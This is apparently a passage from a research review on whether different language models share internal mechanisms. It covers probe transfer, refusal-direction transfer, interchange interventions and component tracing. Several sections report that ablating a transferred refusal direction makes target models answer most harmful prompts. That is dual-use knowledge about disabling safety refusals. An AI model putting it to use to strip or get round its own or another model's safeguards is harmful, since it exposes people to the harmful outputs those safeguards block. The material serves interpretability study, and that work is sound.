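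Unusual prompts can reveal that two language models use different mechanisms for the same behavior. Suppose one model refuses requests that contain dangerous words and another refuses requests with a harmful purpose. They might agree on every prompt in a standard test, and a refusal direction might transfer perfectly between them. But if a harmful request used only innocent words, the first model would answer it and the second would refuse.

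### Shared information that models may not use

Information that many models encode may still have little to do with how they produce their answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) tested this with 14 models from eight families, using 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions.

For each model, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. They then used each probe to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. These predictions were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The models differ in width, and the published methods describe no map between their coordinates, so it is unclear how one model's probe could be applied to another's activations.

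Usama and Chang then removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on, and only 1.5% of the models' answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but don't use it to produce their answers.

The 1.5% comes from very little data. Only five of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models, which Usama and Chang say limited the ablation. With 14 models, that is 70 answers, so 1.5% would be about one changed answer. They repeated the ablation in eight models, using problems that at least ten of the 14 had solved and that the tested model had answered correctly. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7%. They don't report the effect of removing a random subspace of equal size, so some of these changes may be due to general disruption.

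The ablation could also miss information that the models do use. Usama and Chang removed a linear subspace only at the layer where the probe worked best. A nonlinear encoding could survive this, and later layers might rebuild the information from what remains. A signal that a problem is easy can also predict success without helping the model choose the answer. Removing that signal would change few answers even if all the models solved the problem in the same way.

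The result also depends on which features a researcher removes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

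Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. A probe's direction can therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses, so Usama and Chang's low figures don't rule out that the models use some other shared information about correctness.

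Usama and Chang also argue that models encode a problem in similar ways but produce the answer in different ways. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two models' tables of inner products are proportional. CKA fell from 0.875 in the layers before correctness became readable to 0.274 in the layers after.

Other measurements don't show such a collapse. Armstrong and colleagues found a CKA of 0.84 at three quarters of the depth and 0.76 at the last layer, using activations scaled to unit length. Scaling may explain part of the difference, because a few very large activations can dominate CKA without it. In Usama and Chang's data, models with random weights scored higher than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so their CKA values may not reliably reflect what the models have learned.

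### Does the transfer of refusal show a shared mechanism?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the transfer of the refusal direction that "the mechanism corresponds" across models. A narrower reading is that the target model merely responds to steering along the transferred direction much as the source model responds to steering along the original.

The best evidence for a corresponding mechanism comes from removing the transferred direction rather than adding it. Removal tests what the target model does on its own when it receives a harmful request, whereas adding a vector creates an artificial situation. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate map at every layer and removed the transferred direction from each one. Nine target models then refused 9% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 86% normally and 8% when the researchers removed the models' native directions.

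This result suggests that a harmful request produces activation along the transferred directions in the target model, and that this activation is necessary for refusal. If the source model depends on its own direction in the same way, then in both models a harmful request activates the direction, which in turn causes the refusal.

Cheng and colleagues found that the later part of this chain also works similarly in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In each model, about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect of steering. Refusal steering mainly changed what the attention heads copied from earlier tokens. Freezing which tokens they read reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% across the three models.

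The best argument for the narrower reading is that Mistral-7B works as a source although it rarely refuses. It refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded it as a target but kept it as a source. When the fitting text included all the task prompts, all 500 transfers, including those from Mistral, recovered at least 67% of the native effect. Mistral seems to supply the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and the target's later layers turn it into a refusal.

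Even a simple filter that outputs 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones could serve as the source instead of a language model. A least-squares map fitted from this number to the target's activations on the same prompts converts 1 to the target's average activation on harmful prompts and 0 to its average on harmless ones. The map therefore converts the filter's only direction to the difference between the two averages, which is the target's native refusal direction. Recovery is 100%, although the filter has no mechanism for refusing anything.

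This objection applies to maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, which gave recoveries of about 100%. It is much weaker against the general map, which Armstrong and colleagues fitted on ordinary questions. That map's recovery of 54%, though lower, is therefore better evidence that the models' encodings correspond.

An equal effect also doesn't show that two vectors represent the same thing. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to make refusal vectors in Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but acted through largely the same connections. Later layers can produce a refusal from quite different vectors.

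Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. If it means only the chain from harmful request to direction to refusal, the removal experiments support a corresponding mechanism. The definition used here also includes how a model recognises a harmful request and writes the direction, and under that definition the narrower reading fits the evidence better.

### Comparing side effects

Counting refusals measures only one effect of a vector. One vector might cause refusals by making requests seem dangerous to the model, and another by making the model apologise for everything. Both could produce a 100% refusal rate, but only the first should make words such as "illegal" and "weapon" more likely. Comparing how each vector changes the probabilities of thousands of words would reveal the difference.

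Murphy and Brostow made such a comparison for carried and native vectors. They also had each model use its own vector for the same word, which compares two models' later layers more directly. The side effects agreed better for vectors made from average activations than for lens vectors, with a correlation of 0.62 to 0.68 between models from different families. The later layers therefore respond in broadly similar ways, but with substantial differences that a success rate would not show.

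### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether part of an activation has a particular role. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies that part from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as expected. For example, if the part represents a count, copying it from a run with a count of five into a run with a count of three should make the model continue as if it had counted five.

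Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended this test to pairs of models. In the main task, a network sees a number of items followed by a trigger, and must then produce the same number of responses. With models A and B, the method works like this:

1. It learns a rotation for each model. The first few rotated coordinates should contain the information that matters for the task, and the others everything else.
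2. Model A processes a sequence with five items and model B a sequence with three.
3. The first few rotated coordinates from A replace those in B, and the inverse of B's rotation restores B's usual coordinates.
4. B continues from the altered activation. If the alignment is right, it produces five responses.

If *Q*ᴬ and *Q*ᴮ are the rotations and *D* keeps only the first few coordinates, B's altered activation is

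(*Q*ᴮ)⁻¹((*I* − *D*)*Q*ᴮ*h*ᴮ + *DQ*ᴬ*h*ᴬ).

Training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same model. The final score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

Model Alignment Search is a stricter test than stitching, which replaces the whole target activation and usually has to work in only one direction. A stitching map can also rely on information that the source contains but doesn't use. In small recurrent networks trained to count, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of only two dimensions, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four.

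The method can find differences that ordinary similarity measures miss. Grant compared a recurrent network, which updates a single state after each token, with a two-layer transformer trained on the same counting task. Their internal states were fairly similar by CKA, but the swaps mostly failed. Earlier research suggests that this is because the recurrent network keeps a running count, while the transformer counts the earlier tokens again at every step, so changing one activation doesn't change its later counts.

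Most of these networks were tiny, and nobody has yet shown that the method can compare the algorithms of large language models. Grant applied the method to 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek models fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic. The toxic models aligned better with one another than with the nontoxic ones, but the nontoxic models aligned about equally well with both groups.

A successful swap is also evidence only about the information that was swapped. Swapping the outputs of the two AND models would work in both directions, because they agree on every ordinary input. To distinguish their algorithms, a researcher would have to look in model A for a counterpart to model B's inner unit.

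The alignment must also be simple enough that it could fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that almost every network implements every algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. In experiments from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), sufficiently flexible maps aligned networks with an algorithm almost perfectly even when the networks couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained network. A rotation that works, especially on new inputs, is therefore better evidence of shared structure than a flexible nonlinear map that works.

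### Tracing what writes the feature

To find out whether two models' earlier layers compute a feature in the same way, researchers can trace which components write it to the residual stream in each model. The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so its dot product with the feature's direction is the sum of each component's contribution. If the dot product is 4, one attention head might contribute 3, another −0.5, and the multilayer perceptrons (the parts of each layer that process tokens separately) the remaining 1.5.

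Models write the refusal direction in partly similar ways. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), attention components made the largest single contributions in every model, while multilayer perceptrons made smaller ones across many layers. But in Qwen3-4B, the perceptrons in layers 12 and 14 wrote against the direction. Qwen3-4B and a Mistral model each had an early attention component that contributed more than many components much closer to the layer where the researchers measured refusal.

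The attention heads that write a direction also differ in depth between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write a direction common to refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The strongest heads were in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models, but ranged from 12% to 60% of the depth in Gemma. Removing the top five heads reduced the signal along the common direction more than removing random heads did, so these heads contribute to it.

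Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with almost full recovery. The tracing studies used different models and methods, but together they suggest that a refusal direction can transfer between models with different writers. One model might do the same computation earlier than another, so the different depths don't prove that the algorithms differ. A better test would be to change one word of a harmful request and check whether the writers in both models respond in the same way.

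A complete comparison may be hard because many components can contribute to the refusal direction. For one model, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured how much each attention head contributes specifically to that direction. The leading head supplied 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten supplied 45%, and the top 67 supplied 80%. Multilayer perceptrons contributed another large part of the signal. Comparing only the top few heads of this model with those of another would leave out more than half of what its heads contribute.

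Shared components don't establish a shared mechanism either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task within one model. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Replacing the names with letters gave a different circuit, and neither circuit worked on the other's prompts in any of the three models tested. Across all the pairs of circuits that failed in both directions, the two circuits shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections. Even two circuits found from separate halves of the same data shared only 58%.

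### When a transfer fails

A failed transfer may reflect a real difference between the models. A transfer can also fail between models that share a mechanism, because of poor coverage, the wrong layer, the wrong strength or a nonlinear relation.

The depth at which a model's own direction works varies between models, so it is easy to choose the wrong layer. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal direction worked only three quarters of the way through the model. At that depth, Llama-3.1-8B's own refusal direction makes Llama refuse at most 6% of harmless prompts, but the direction from halfway through can make it refuse all of them.

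Testing a direction at only one strength can be just as misleading. Across Armstrong and colleagues' ten targets, native directions caused refusals on 9% of harmless prompts at a strength of 0.1 and on 88% at 0.8. At 1.2 the rate fell to 74% as the outputs began to break down. The ranking of two maps can also depend on strength. When Murphy and Brostow carried word directions into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, ridge regression scored 85% and a rotation 72% at a low strength. At a higher strength, the rotation rose to 87% and ridge regression fell below 85%.

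A transferred direction sometimes fails because of how researchers compute it. In Phi-3-mini, adding task prompts to the text used to fit the map made the transferred directions worse at removing refusals, although it helped in most other models. Armstrong and colleagues traced this to scaling every activation to unit length. Scaling made the direction faulty, and the better map reproduced that faulty direction more accurately. Phi-3-mini's own direction also failed when they computed it from scaled activations, with the model still refusing 81% of harmful prompts, compared with 13% when they used raw activations.

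To check for poor coverage, a researcher can add relevant text and refit the map. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest refusal recovery with the general map, but after Armstrong and colleagues added task prompts, average recovery was at least 97% for every target. The earlier failure therefore didn't reflect a missing direction in Qwen.

A linear map can fail even when both models have the same information, because their representations of it may be related nonlinearly. Suppose the source represents temperature as one number, −1 for cold, 0 for mild and 1 for hot. The target uses two numbers, (0, 1) for cold, (0, 0) for mild and (1, 0) for hot. Moving from mild to hot adds 1 in the source and should add (1, 0) in the target. With equally many cold, mild and hot texts, the best affine map converts this change to (0.5, −0.5), which is half the required increase in the first number and an unwanted decrease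 in the second.

Fitting a nonlinear map to the same data can reveal what a linear map misses. Armstrong and colleagues' nonlinear map didn't improve refusal steering, but it increased recovery from 71% to 88% for removing refusals, so the relation between the models may not be entirely linear.

A real difference between the models is a good explanation only after a researcher has checked these alternatives. The same applies to a crosscoder feature that seems exclusive to one model because it failed to transfer. The case for a real difference is stronger if each model's own direction works in that model but fails when transferred to the other. The case is also clear when the target model's own direction doesn't work in it. For example, Mistral-7B's direction makes other models refuse, so Mistral-7B appears to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but its later layers rarely turn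 that distinction into a refusal.
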